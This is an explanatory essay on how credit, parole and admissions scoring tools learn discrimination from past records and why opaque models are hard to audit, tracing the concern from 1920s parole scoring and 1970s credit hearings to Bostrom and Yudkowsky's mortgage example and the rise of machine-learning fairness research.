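# Early AI safety concerns about opaque decision tools: discrimination learned from data and the difficulty of auditing a model's reasons

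## How a scoring tool is built, and what discrimination and opacity mean

A scoring tool is a model that turns facts about a person into a number, which an institution then uses to decide, for example, whether to lend to them, interview them, or release them from jail. Since the 1970s, critics have complained that a model that learns from past records may learn the discrimination in them, and that nobody may be able to explain why it led to a particular refusal. The same complaints appeared in writing on AI safety from about 2011. Both problems arise from how the tools work, as the example of a small consumer loan shows.

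### From application to decision

Suppose an applicant named Ruth asks a bank for $8,000 to replace her car. Her form shows three years in her job, one year at her address, a rented apartment, an income of $4,200 a month and no late payments in the past two years. A loan officer could read this and decide from experience. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), such officers often use hurdles, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and may stop considering an application that fails one of them. A scoring tool weighs all the answers together, so a strong answer can make up for a weak one.

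The bank has to build or buy the tool before Ruth applies. Building starts with records of earlier borrowers. Each record contains features and a label. The features are the facts the model receives as input, such as income or postcode. The label is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict, in this case repayment or default. The features must date from before the outcome, because the bank will have only that kind of information when it scores Ruth. Most people repay, so builders usually struggle to find enough defaults; the Federal Reserve cites a traditional rule of thumb of at least 1,500. Credit records can yield hundreds of candidate features, and the builders keep only the ones that predict best.

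Then comes fitting. A common form of model for this purpose, logistic regression, is a weighted sum:

ln(odds of repayment) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The odds are the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default. Each x stands for a possible answer, and is 1 if the answer applies to the applicant and 0 if not. Each w is the weight of that answer, and b is a constant. Fitting, which is all that "learning" means here, is the search for the values of b and the weights that make the outcomes in the records as probable as possible. If renters in the records defaulted more often than owners, other things being equal, renting gets a lower weight than owning, even though nobody programmed that pattern into the model.

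Raw weights are awkward decimals, so lenders rescale them. Katie Howgate, in an introduction to scorecards on Lancaster University's website, gives a common recipe: multiply by 20/ln 2, so that every additional 20 points double the odds. The result is a scorecard, a scoring tool that adds a fixed number of points for each answer. The software company MathWorks describes it as a lookup table, and Ruth's bank might use this one:

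| Feature | Points available | Ruth's answer | Ruth's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | under 2 years 0; 2 to 5 years 10; over 5 years 20 | 3 years | 10 |
| Time at current address | under 2 years 0; 2 years or more 10 | 1 year | 0 |
| Housing | rents 0; owns 15 | rents | 0 |
| Monthly income | under $3,000 0; $3,000 to $5,000 15; over $5,000 25 | $4,200 | 15 |
| Late payments in past two years | none 30; one 10; two or more 0 | none | 30 |

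Ruth's score is 55. The bank lends only to applicants who score at least 60, its cut-off, so it refuses her.

Banks set the cut-off according to how much risk they will accept, as explained in *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of the manual for bank examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Suppose the cut-off is 60 and a score of 60 means odds of repayment of 20 to 1. Ruth's score, five points lower, then means odds of 20 × 2^(−5/20), or about 17 to 1. Her chance of default is roughly 5.6 percent, against 4.8 percent at the cut-off. The bank rejects every applicant with Ruth's score, though it expects about 94 in every 100 of them to repay. Because the score is based on people who resemble Ruth on five features, the bank cannot use it to determine whether she is one of the 94.

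Still, Ruth could learn a lot from the table if she saw it. One more year at her address would have raised her score to 65 and got her the loan. So would more time in her job. A single late payment would have put her at 35, far too low for the loan.

### When nobody can look up the points

The bank might then replace the scorecard with a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions (does the applicant rent? has she held her job for more than four years?) that ends in a small number. The fitting program builds a tree, measures the remaining errors, builds another tree to reduce them, and repeats this hundreds of times. Ruth's answers determine one path through each tree, and her score is the sum of the numbers at the ends of those paths. A model with 500 trees, each six questions deep, can have up to 32,000 of these endpoints.

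A neural network instead computes its score in layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The units in the next layer do the same with the first layer's results, and so on until a single unit outputs the score. A modest network with 50 features and two intermediate layers of 100 units each has 15,301 adjustable numbers.

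With the trees or the network, the bank still starts from features and labels, gets a score, and compares it with a cut-off. But while renting lowers every applicant's score by the same 15 points on the scorecard, its effect in these models depends on the other answers. Renting may greatly lower the score of an applicant with a low income, make no difference for someone who has just changed jobs, and even raise a few people's scores. Such models are attractive because they can pick up combinations of answers that a plain sum of points misses. This flexibility also means that nobody can simply look up how much renting counted against Ruth. The bank has her form and her score, but often, as *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* observes of neural networks, it has no clear view of which parts of the input mattered to the result.

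### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

None of the five features in the table is a protected attribute, a trait that the law forbids institutions to use as a basis for certain decisions. For credit in the United States, the protected attributes are race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of consumer-credit rights. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, as long as age does not count against the elderly, but not any of the other protected attributes. US credit records do not identify a person's race or sex.

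Leaving the protected attribute out does not settle whether a tool discriminates, because discrimination has two legal senses. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means an unjustified worse outcome for a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. The Supreme Court described such practices as ones that "fall more harshly on one group than another" and that business necessity does not justify. There is a dispute over which statutes cover disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, gives both definitions but denies that the credit statute covers disparate impact.

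Suppose first that the bank takes ten points off every woman's score, but the women who apply have better payment records than the men, so the same share of each group passes the cut-off. This is disparate treatment without disparate impact. The rule treats women and men differently, although their approval rates match. A woman whose answers earn 65 points ends with 55 and is refused a loan, while a man who gave the same answers gets one.

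For the reverse, suppose a mortgage lender makes no loans under $100,000 in a city where Black buyers mostly buy homes that cost less than that. The lender set the minimum because smaller loans bring in too little to cover their paperwork, and it applies it to everybody. There is no disparate treatment, because the lender didn't consider race. But there is disparate impact if a modest flat fee would have covered the paperwork just as well, because the lender then has no good excuse for turning away far more Black applicants than white ones.

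A neutrally worded rule can still be disparate treatment if it was chosen in order to discriminate. If the lender had picked the $100,000 minimum to keep Black buyers out, it would have committed disparate treatment by deliberately using a stand-in for race. The Office of Legal Counsel agrees with this reading. Intent is awkward to apply to a fitted model, which may come to rely on a proxy (a feature or combination of features that carries information about a protected attribute) without anyone having intended it.

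### What stands between Ruth and a reason

Ruth wants to know why the bank refused her. A model is opaque when the person who needs its reasons cannot read them. Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources in a 2016 paper on machine-learning algorithms. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) summarizes them as deliberate secrecy, the reader's lack of technical training, and a mismatch between the model's mathematics and the scale on which people reason.

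Even a simple model can be opaque if it is kept secret. The five-line table is completely opaque to Ruth if the bank doesn't share it, and the FDIC lists among the drawbacks of credit bureau scores that their details are mostly confidential. A model can also be opaque because the reader lacks training, which depends on the reader as much as the model. If the bank sent Ruth the logistic equation, or the program that computes it, a statistician could explain her refusal in a minute and she perhaps could not. The network with 15,301 numbers is opaque even to the statistician because of its complexity. The statistician can inspect every number, but none of them is a reason for the decision. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people who are competent to understand a model in principle may fail in practice because it has too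 many connections for anyone to work through.

Disclosure removes secrecy almost by definition. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) builds on Burrell's analysis and treats secrecy as the case in which disclosure restores oversight. When the obstacle is lack of training, disclosure helps only if the documents reach someone who can read them, whether Ruth learns to do so or a regulator or an expert reads them for her. When the obstacle is complexity, publishing the model does little, because the bank's own experts already have everything that would be published and still struggle to understand the model. These sources of opacity can also overlap. A court that forces a lender to hand over a secret neural network removes the secrecy but not the complexity.

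Besold and Uckelman rank the difficulties in almost the opposite order. They write that secrecy can be hard to solve, and that in some cases people may not want it solved, whereas a system that explains its own decisions could relieve both of the other problems. The two rankings conflict less than they seem to, because whether disclosure would work is a separate question from whether anyone can compel it, and because Besold and Uckelman's optimism about complexity depends on explanations that are faithful to the model.

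The bank chose to use a complex network. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* describes opacity from complexity as inherent to machine learning, but Ruth's scorecard learned its weights from data too, and she could read it easily. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, stress that decision-makers choose their models and argue that the performance lost by using a more explainable one is often small. Eight years earlier, Besold and Uckelman thought the loss was often significant. The loss varies from task to task, so a bank that defends an opaque model as more accurate ought to show the figures for its own loans.

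Cofone and Strandburg add that disclosure can be useful even when no one can follow the model's calculations. The bank could say which past borrowers supplied the records, what it counted as a default, and what the fitting program optimized. Ruth would still not learn why she scored 55, but an outsider could learn that the records came from a single wealthy suburb, or that the label counted a payment one day late as a default. Either would be a reason to distrust the scores.

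### Difference, route and justification

Suppose the bank approves 60 percent of the men who apply and 45 percent of the women. People who argue about this gap are often arguing about different questions: whether the tool treats the groups differently, how it comes to do so, and whether the difference is justified.

An auditor can find out whether a tool's decisions differ between men and women by counting them. This requires a list of decisions and the sex of each applicant, which a lender may not have on file, but it does not require looking inside the model. Opacity is therefore not a great obstacle to this check, provided that someone can obtain the decisions. People can disagree about what to count, since a tool may approve two groups equally often and still make more mistakes about one of them.

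The cause of the gap is harder to find. Fifteen percentage points could come from a deduction somebody wrote into the scorecard, from a feature somebody chose because it tracks sex, or from a feature included only because it predicts default, which happens to track sex as well. The gap could also arise because women's defaults were recorded more thoroughly than men's in the labels, or because the women who applied this year had lower incomes. Each cause needs a different fix, though the gap looks the same in every case. This is where an opaque model does the most harm. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), issued with other US agencies, warns that the workings of some systems are unclear even to their developers, which makes it harder for them to know whether the system is fair.

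Even a complete explanation of how a tool reached a decision doesn't settle whether the decision was justified. The "effects test", which the CFPB removed from its credit rules in April 2026, shows what answering that question involves. According to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a neutral practice that fell disproportionately on a protected group was unlawful unless it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less discriminatory way. Applying such a test to Ruth's bank would require knowing how well time at an address predicts default, what the bank would lose by dropping it, and what it could use instead. Someone would then have to judge how much lost profit is too much to ask of the bank, which statistics alone cannot determine.

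Cofone and Strandburg therefore propose that a large gap between groups should require an institution to explain itself and disclose more, but should not by itself count as proof of illegal discrimination. Equal approval rates do not show that a tool is free of discrimination either, because it can approve men and women at the same rate and still deduct ten points from a woman's score for her sex.

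## Early disputes over statistical scoring in credit, parole and admissions

The Illinois parole board was using a statistical score about 25 years before the first commercial credit scorecard appeared. Most Illinois prisoners served indeterminate sentences, so the board decided when to release them. Until 1927 a supervisor and three assistants dealt with thousands of prisoners, far more than they could manage. According to Harcourt (2003), in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, they spent two or three minutes with each man whose case they reached and relied heavily on what the prosecutor had written about him. Lawyers and politicians lobbied for the prisoners they favored.

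Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, proposed in 1928 to put parole decisions on a scientific basis. He took the records of 3,000 paroled men, 1,000 from each of three prisons, and noted whether each man had violated his parole. For each of 21 features, he compared the violation rate in every category with the average rate, and he gave a man one point if the rate in his category was lower. The violation rate was 1.5 percent among men with 16 to 21 points and 76 percent among men with two to four points. Burgess calculated these rates on the same men whose records had determined the points, which makes any method look more accurate than it will be on new cases.

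The features included a man's offense, criminal record and work history, but also his father's nationality, the type of neighborhood he came from, and his "social type", such as hobo, gangster, farm boy or ne'er-do-well. Recent immigrant groups such as Italians and Poles had the lowest violation rates and older ones such as the Irish and Germans the highest, so a man could gain or lose a point because of his father's birthplace. Some of the categories were also unreliable predictors. Drug addicts violated parole in 4.3 percent of cases at one prison and 83.3 percent at another.

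In *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, Stevenson and Cox (2026) tie the tool to the belief that some people are criminals by nature. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and his private notes sorted neighborhoods into nine categories, two of which were explicitly Black. Stevenson and Cox concede that bad origins do not discredit today's tools. The neighborhood categories still matter because they show that a feature called "neighborhood" recorded race from the start.

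Burgess expected skeptics to say that human nature was too variable to predict. He answered that, as in insurance, predictions had to hold only on average, not for each man. The parole board accepted this. Ferris Laune, the state's "Sociologist and Actuary" at Joliet prison, reports in *A Technique for Developing Criteria of Parolability* that Illinois employed sociologists to apply the method to all male prisoners who came before the board. Versions of it stayed in use for decades. Other states were slower to adopt scoring. The first version of California's score used race as one of its four features.

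### The first credit scorecards

Credit scoring began as a business venture. The engineer Bill Fair and his partner Earl Isaac wrote to fifty large American lenders offering to calculate the odds that an applicant would default, and one replied. By 1958 their company, Fair Isaac, had installed its first two scorecards, one for the St. Louis area and one for Louisiana. According to *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012), a history of the company based on accounts from former employees and congressional records, clerks in small loan offices added up the points by hand, which limited the cards to about ten to twelve questions. The cards used questions that lenders already asked, about age, marital status, housing, time in a job and whether the applicant had a telephone.

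Any clerk could read the early credit scorecards, but applicants could not see them. Applicants knew what the lender asked without knowing how many points each answer earned. Fair Isaac advised lenders not to advertise the points, in case people changed their answers to score higher.

### The credit hearings of 1974 and 1975

In 1974 Congress barred lenders from considering sex or marital status, and it held further hearings on whether to add race, age and other attributes. Many of the bill's supporters objected to statistical lending in general. Representative Leonor Sullivan said the law would make a creditor look at the individual rather than the losses of "a class of debtors". The US Commission on Civil Rights advised lenders not to use actuarial or statistical findings at all. On this view even an accurate scorecard was unfair, because it judged an applicant by the records of other people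 who had given the same answers.

Most of the vivid cases that witnesses described involved blanket rules. A Mr. Brown of Lakewood, New Jersey, applied for a credit card at the issuer's invitation. He had a retirement income of over $14,000 and $50,000 in securities, owned his apartment outright, and owed Texaco $50. The issuer turned him down, and he concluded that being retired was "the damning condition".

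Montgomery Ward, a large retailer and one of Fair Isaac's oldest customers, used such cases to argue that its own method was different. Its assistant credit manager told Congress that lenders used to "blackball" whole groups, but that a scorecard did not, because "no single characteristic can be the sole determinant for credit denial". Ward's 26 regional scorecards each used about twelve features and together allowed roughly half a trillion combinations of answers. The points given to a feature depended on how well it separated good accounts from bad ones. Owning a home would count for a lot if homeowners held 90 percent of good accounts and only 20 percent of bad ones, while sex would count for nothing if men held 60 percent of both.

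Sheldon Feldman of the Federal Trade Commission then described a scorecard that counted strongly against this defense. Household Finance, a major finance company, had given white applicants seven points, applicants of Spanish origin four, and Black applicants none. Feldman said that two people could match in every other respect and the company would lend to one and refuse the other because of race.

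Both men were right about the arithmetic. Seven points out of a much larger total could not get a strong application refused or a weak one approved, so race never decided a case by itself, but it decided every case close enough to the cut-off. Ruth scored 55 against a cut-off of 60. If her bank had added Household's points for race to its card, she would have scored 62 as a white applicant and got the loan. She would have scored 59 as an applicant of Spanish origin and 55 as a Black applicant, and the bank would have refused her. Ward's half a trillion combinations do not change this, because the same seven points separate white from Black applicants in all of them.

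The bank card association Interbank asked Congress to forbid only decisions based "solely" on race, color, religion or national origin. No score is based solely on one feature, so that wording would have allowed Household's scorecard. Congress did not accept the exemption. In 1976 it extended the law to race, age and the other attributes, and the law applied to scorecards as well as loan officers.

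Household replied that the card had been an experiment by an outside company, Fair Isaac. It said that it had dropped the card voluntarily in 1970, before the Justice Department began to investigate, and that the card's final version gave no points for race.

### Two scorecards, with and without race

Fair Isaac's own people gave a different, more flattering account of the Household project. Robert Sanderson, who worked on it in 1970, told Poon in an interview 34 years later that Household's application form had a box for race. At a meeting, a Household executive said he had a feeling that, all other things being equal, a Black man would not pay as well as a white man. Isaac proposed checking the data. His team built two scorecards from a large share of Household's customers, one that used race and one that did not. Sanderson said the results were identical.

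On one reading, the test showed that race did not matter. The executive's claim was about people who were alike in every other respect, and the data did not support it. A lender who knew an applicant's job, housing and payment record would gain nothing by also knowing the applicant's race. It could remove the box from its form without making its predictions worse, and the racial points looked like plain prejudice.

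Sanderson also told Poon that race by itself did predict repayment in the Household data, with white men repaying more often than Black men. It added almost nothing only once the other features were in the model. This allows another reading, in which those features already captured what race could predict about repayment, for example because more Black customers rented and renters defaulted more often. The scorecard without race would then give Black applicants lower scores on average, much as the scorecard with race did, and removing race would do little for them.

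Poon writes that the test proved equal repayment among Household's racial groups. That does not fit Sanderson's remark, and the second reading fits it better. But the two readings are compatible, because race can be useless to a lender who has the other features when those features already carry information about race. The test could not settle whether those features were fair grounds for refusing someone credit.

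Poon points out that the data covered only people to whom Household had already lent. If its staff had been stricter with Black applicants, those who got through would have been unusually safe borrowers, and their records would be a poor guide to the people the staff had turned away. To show that race was irrelevant among everyone who applied, Isaac would have needed to know how the rejected applicants would have repaid, and nobody knew that. Identical overall results also do not mean that both cards would have refused the same people. The test was good evidence against one executive's hunch, but it did little to support any broader conclusion.

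At a Senate hearing in 1978, a senator asked Bill Fair of Fair Isaac whether the law should let him use race in credit scoring. Fair said it should, and gave the same answer for religion, sex, age, marital status and ethnic origin. He argued that a feature that demonstrably predicted repayment was not a stereotype, and that removing it would only lead lenders to accept more bad risks and refuse more good ones. If Congress wanted to favor some group, he said, it should state how much that group's acceptance rate ought to rise. Lenders would comply, and everybody could measure whether they had. Such a target would have applied no matter which features carried information about race, whereas a ban on one feature leaves all the others in use.

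### Scoring on whatever correlates

Capon (1978), in *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants*, granted that point scoring may be objective but objected that it also lets creditors discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. The complaint is easier to understand given that the builders of scoring systems considered any answer that improved the prediction and did not try to explain why it did.

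A sample credit scorecard that Fair Isaac printed in its customer newsletter in 1977 gave applicants 35 points for less than a year in a job and 30 for between one and four and a half years, so a worker who stayed past the first anniversary lost five points. Applicants who had an account with a finance company got 22 fewer points than those who had none. Both patterns may have good explanations, but lenders could use the card without knowing them. A researcher at Purdue University, in a study for a national commission on consumer finance, found that the usual application questions worked poorly for people with low incomes. She suggested that lenders might try asking about church and club membership, or which magazines and newspapers a person read.

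A scorecard that worked for one kind of loan did not always work for another, either. A senior vice president of a Dallas bank told Congress he was amazed that the scorecard for its credit cards did not separate good accounts from bad in its check-credit business, another form of revolving loan. If the features had measured something like a person's reliability, they would probably have worked for both.

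Capon's objection concerns the individual, and it would stand even if every racial group had the same approval rate. An applicant refused for having spent two years in a job has no way to argue the point, because nobody ever claimed that two years in a job was a fault. Lenders can fairly reply that they have to use something, and that a pattern found in thousands of accounts is a more accurate guide than a banker's theory of character. But this reasoning would also admit features that predict repayment only because they follow race or sex, and a builder who never asks why a feature works will not notice them.

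The industry's second reply was that scoring should be compared with the lending practices it replaced. Some evidence supported this argument. The Federal Trade Commission had documented lenders who automatically refused mixed-race couples. A retired Fair Isaac executive remembered a lunch in the mid-1970s at which the president of a southern finance company deplored that women and Black people could vote. Compared with leaving decisions to such a man, using a card that awards the same points for the same answers looks like progress. American Banker's *Managing Credit Risk Means Getting the Right Mix*, a later comment in defense of scoring, describes a hypothetical single mother from a minority, with a modest salary and a couple of late payments, whom a loan officer would never consider. It says a scoring system "just might" find her a better risk than a well-paid white man.

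A scorecard might approve a woman whom a prejudiced loan officer would reject, but the example is hypothetical. Supporting it would require figures on how many such applicants each method approved and how they repaid, and American Banker offers none at this point. The argument also treats the scorecard and the officer as alternatives, although scorecards were often based on such officers' files. Poon concludes that a scorecard is as racist and sexist as the past decisions it reproduces. Sanderson freely accepted that less privileged groups would be rejected more often because they scored lower.

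The scoring companies lost the argument in Congress but benefited from the outcome. Lenders now had to show that they treated applicants consistently, and Sanderson recalled that this led a number of reluctant lenders to buy scorecards.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

The credit models were at least meant to predict an event, default, whereas a London medical school built a program that predicted its own staff's opinions.

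St George's had about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places and interviewed roughly a quarter of them. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to do the first round of selection. He hoped it would save work and remove inconsistencies between the people who read the forms. He analyzed how they chose applicants and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90 to 95 percent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it was doing all of the initial selection. This account comes from *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), a British Medical Journal editorial on the findings of the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated the school.

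The national application form did not ask about race. The school inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth, and the program used this in the score. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. According to the editorial, as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

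Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, has described how he discovered that sex and race affected applicants' scores. He had noticed a handwritten number on the forms of the students he interviewed and had written to the dean four times about selection. The dean told him that he would not understand the computer program. In November 1986, through an open door, he saw William Evans, a junior administrator, processing applications on the screen. Collier asked him to enter one candidate as male and Caucasian, which gave a score of 19, and then as female and non-Caucasian, which gave 37. Lower scores were better, and the school would have interviewed the candidate with the first score and rejected the same candidate with the second. Evans added that the program weighed race much more heavily than sex.

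When Collier told Franglen that the program was illegal, Franglen answered, "It used to be worse." Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission, which found it guilty of discrimination. The school tried to trace people who might have suffered and offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

The program was simple enough to understand. Somebody had written weights for race and sex into it, and anyone with access could read them or, like Collier, change two entries and see the score change. A senior committee of the school reviewed the program before its adoption and saw nothing wrong with it. Evans raised concerns internally in 1984, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential, partly so that Collier would not hear of it. The Commission criticized the fact that many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and that those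 who knew did not report the bias. The program ran for four years. Making a model readable does little good unless people who would object to its contents get to see it.

As the editorial stresses, the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already there. This is why the case became so well known, since the program's close match with the panel, which was the school's evidence that it worked, also showed how well it had copied the panel's prejudice. But human readers are inconsistent, and an applicant with a foreign surname might have been lucky enough to get a reader who didn't mark her down for it. To the extent that Franglen succeeded in removing this inconsistency, such applicants lost that chance.

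About 12 percent of the students at St George's had non-European names, against 5 percent at Westminster, another London medical school. By that measure St George's looked like one of the better schools, even though it had been found guilty of discrimination. The editorial found this more worrying than reassuring, because it raised the question of what the other schools were doing, and they had no program that anyone could inspect. It added that the share of minority students means little without knowing their share among the applicants. The Commission therefore recommended that the application form ask about race, so that the two shares could be compared.

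### Defining bias and fairness

By the 1990s there were enough such cases for a general account. *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favor of others. A credit system that marks people down for ethnic surnames meets both conditions. A program that makes random mistakes is bad but not biased in this sense, because its mistakes aren't systematic. A credit system that turns down people who consistently fail to pay their bills isn't biased either, because that is a reasonable ground for refusing a loan.

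Friedman and Nissenbaum divided bias into three kinds by its source. Preexisting bias enters a system from the attitudes and practices of people or institutions, as it did at St George's. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from the way designers handle them. A scorecard with room for only a dozen questions could be an example, if it left out the questions on which some group did well. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or the society around the system change. In the 1970s, for instance, many stores stopped taking personal checks from people without a credit card, and retired people who had always paid cash had to apply for credit for the first time. A scorecard that gave points for earlier borrowing would have begun to count against them, even though its scoring had not changed. The scheme helps identify the cause of a bias, but the definition of bias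 depends heavily on the word "unfairly", and Fair and Capon would have disagreed about what that word covers.

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces how researchers on educational and employment tests tried to define fairness with a formula, from the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to the mid-1970s. Anne Cleary called a test biased if it consistently predicted too high or too low a result for members of some group. Robert Thorndike wanted the number of people selected from each group to be in proportion to the number who would succeed, and Nancy Cole wanted a test to select the same share of each group's potential successes. In 1971 Richard Darlington showed that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or group membership is uncorrelated with the outcome. The work mostly stopped after 1976, when several of the researchers decided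 that each formula contained a value judgment that statistics could not make for them. Most of it had been forgotten by 2016, when machine-learning researchers introduced "equality of opportunity", which is mathematically the same as Cole's 1973 criterion.

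## How the worry entered AI safety and machine-learning research

By the late 1970s most of the researchers who had tried to define a fair test had given up, and few computer scientists took up the question for another thirty years. Part of the new interest then came from two writers who were mainly concerned with machines far more intelligent than people, but who chose a mortgage lender as their first example.

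The mortgage example opens a handbook chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), *The ethics of artificial intelligence*. Nick Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on the safety of future AI at a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They had released the text well before the handbook came out. Pendleton (2011) quoted the example that September in a blog post, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*.

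### The mortgage example

In the story, a bank uses a learning algorithm to recommend which mortgages to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank answers that the algorithm cannot have discriminated because it never receives applicants' race, and that this was one reason for adopting it. Yet the approval rate for Black applicants has been falling steadily. In a test with ten real applicants whom a separate panel of human judges considers equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the Black ones.

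If the bank's model is a complicated neural network, or was produced by a genetic algorithm (a method that evolves programs through variation and selection), Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it may be nearly impossible to learn why, or even how, its decisions depend on race. Decision trees and Bayesian networks (diagrams of how features depend on one another, with probabilities attached) are easier to inspect. An auditor might discover that such a model uses the addresses of people who were born in very poor areas or used to live in them.

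Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that developers should make algorithms "transparent to inspection" as well as powerful. A robot arm that must not crush people poses a programming problem but no new ethical one. A program that takes over a social task from people is different, they argue, because it also takes over the task's social requirements. Loan officers have to give reasons, so a program that replaces them should too. It should also be predictable to the people it governs and hard to manipulate, and somebody should be responsible when it fails. They doubt that letting officials override the program would be enough, because an official who wrongly overrides it takes the blame, while one who follows it can blame the machine.

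The claim that a model can discriminate by race without being given race as an input was not new. Fair Isaac's second scorecard for Household had no points for race, and it probably still gave Black applicants lower scores on average. The story adds a bank that defends its model by saying it isn't given applicants' race, but can't inspect the model to check this defense.

### What the ten applicants show

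The falling approval rate is weak evidence by itself, so the case against the bank depends on the ten applicants. If interest rates had risen, the approval rate might have fallen for white applicants too. Old addresses don't explain a steady fall, because a fixed model that scores the same sort of applicants every year would approve about the same share each time. The bank must have kept refitting the model to new records, or the applicants must have changed, and the chapter mentions neither.

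In the story, a test reveals the discrimination without anyone looking inside the model, and the same test would work on a neural network, a decision tree or a loan officer. The model's opacity causes problems later, when the bank has to explain the result to a court and decide what to change.

Opacity also makes discrimination somewhat harder to detect. The ten applicants are only "apparently" equally qualified, and the bank could reply that the panel misjudged them, perhaps by giving too little weight to the white applicants' steadier payment records. If the model were readable, anyone could check whether payment records made the difference. With an opaque model, there is only the panel's opinion to compare with the model's score. Collier did not have this difficulty at St George's because the program there had an entry for race, which he could change while leaving the rest of the form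 alone. When a model never receives race, the tester has to find different people who match, and the bank can always dispute the match or object that ten is a very small number.

In the story, the type of model matters most when the bank tries to fix the problem. If an auditor finds the old addresses in a decision tree, the bank can delete them, refit the tree and run the test again. Fixing a neural network is harder. The bank can delete one feature at a time, refit, and see whether the gap shrinks, although this may fail if several features carry the same information. It also has every number in the network and can run it on as many imaginary applicants as it likes. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore go too far when they imagine a refusal whose reason "nobody can find out even in principle". Pendleton's comparison with query optimizers, the programs that decide how a database will carry out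 a search, seems closer to the truth. He had worked with them and found it quite hard to learn why an optimizer had made a bad choice, even though their makers supply very powerful tools for studying those choices.

The story ends too early, when the auditor finds the addresses. Past addresses might predict default well, for instance because people from poor areas have less family money to fall back on. If so, the court would have to decide whether that accuracy justified the harm to Black applicants.

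### How far anyone can read trees

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's praise for decision trees holds for small ones. A small tree might first check whether an applicant has ever lived in one of twelve listed postcodes and, if so, refuse the application unless the applicant earns over $6,000 a month. An auditor could see the problem in a minute. But a single tree that is twenty levels deep can have more than a million endpoints, and Ruth's bank might use a set of 500 trees.

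An auditor could still prove that such a set of trees uses old addresses, for example by finding them in 180 of the 500 trees. But she would not know how much they hurt a particular applicant, since their effect differs from tree to tree. To find the total effect, she would have to change the address, run all 500 trees again and compare the scores, as she would with a neural network.

So the contrast between trees and networks is really one between small and large models. Ruth could easily read the logistic regression behind her scorecard, and that model is a neural network with no intermediate layers and a single unit that applies the usual S-shaped function to a weighted sum.

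### Fairness research in computer science and law

Computer scientists had begun to look for discrimination in data a few years before the mortgage story. In 2008 Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini published "Discrimination-aware data mining". Their method searches a file of past decisions for rules and measures how much a protected attribute changes them. Suppose a lender refuses 20 percent of the renters who want a car loan, but 50 percent of the women among them. The refusal rate for the women is 2.5 times the rate for the whole group. A program can calculate this ratio for every combination of features in the file and list the combinations where it exceeds a chosen limit. The file must record each applicant's sex, but the method works whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decisions.

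For some years this remained a small subject. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe a "trickle of papers" each year, going back at least to the 2008 paper. In December 2014 Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt held the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) alongside a large machine-learning conference in Montreal. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) treats the workshop as the point when a research community began to form. The workshop grew into a separate conference, now called FAccT, which first met in 2018. Chouldechova and Roth wrote that fairness had by then become a major subfield of machine learning, but that its understanding of basic questions, such as what fairness should mean, was still in its infancy.

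Lawyers and officials were working on the same subject. Barocas and the lawyer Andrew Selbst wrote an influential analysis of how American discrimination law applies to data mining. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the law professor Frank Pasquale complained that credit bureaus, search companies and banks collect a great deal of information about people while keeping their own methods secret. His black boxes are mostly ones that their owners could open, unlike the network in the mortgage story, which even the bank can't understand. A 2014 White House report warned that automated uses of personal data could weaken civil-rights protections in housing, credit and employment. A second report, in 2016, examined credit, hiring, college admissions and criminal justice. It raised concerns but also suggested that new kinds of data might help people with no borrowing history get loans.

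*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) offers several reasons why people in different fields focused on discrimination rather than other complaints about scoring tools. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and later left the field, thinks fairness gave computer scientists a clean mathematical problem, legal scholars new puzzles under old statutes, and journalists a story that readers understood at once. Bias is also easier to measure in one central program than in the scattered decisions of many officials. In the mid-to-late 2010s, the idea that algorithms can be biased went from the fringe to near consensus.

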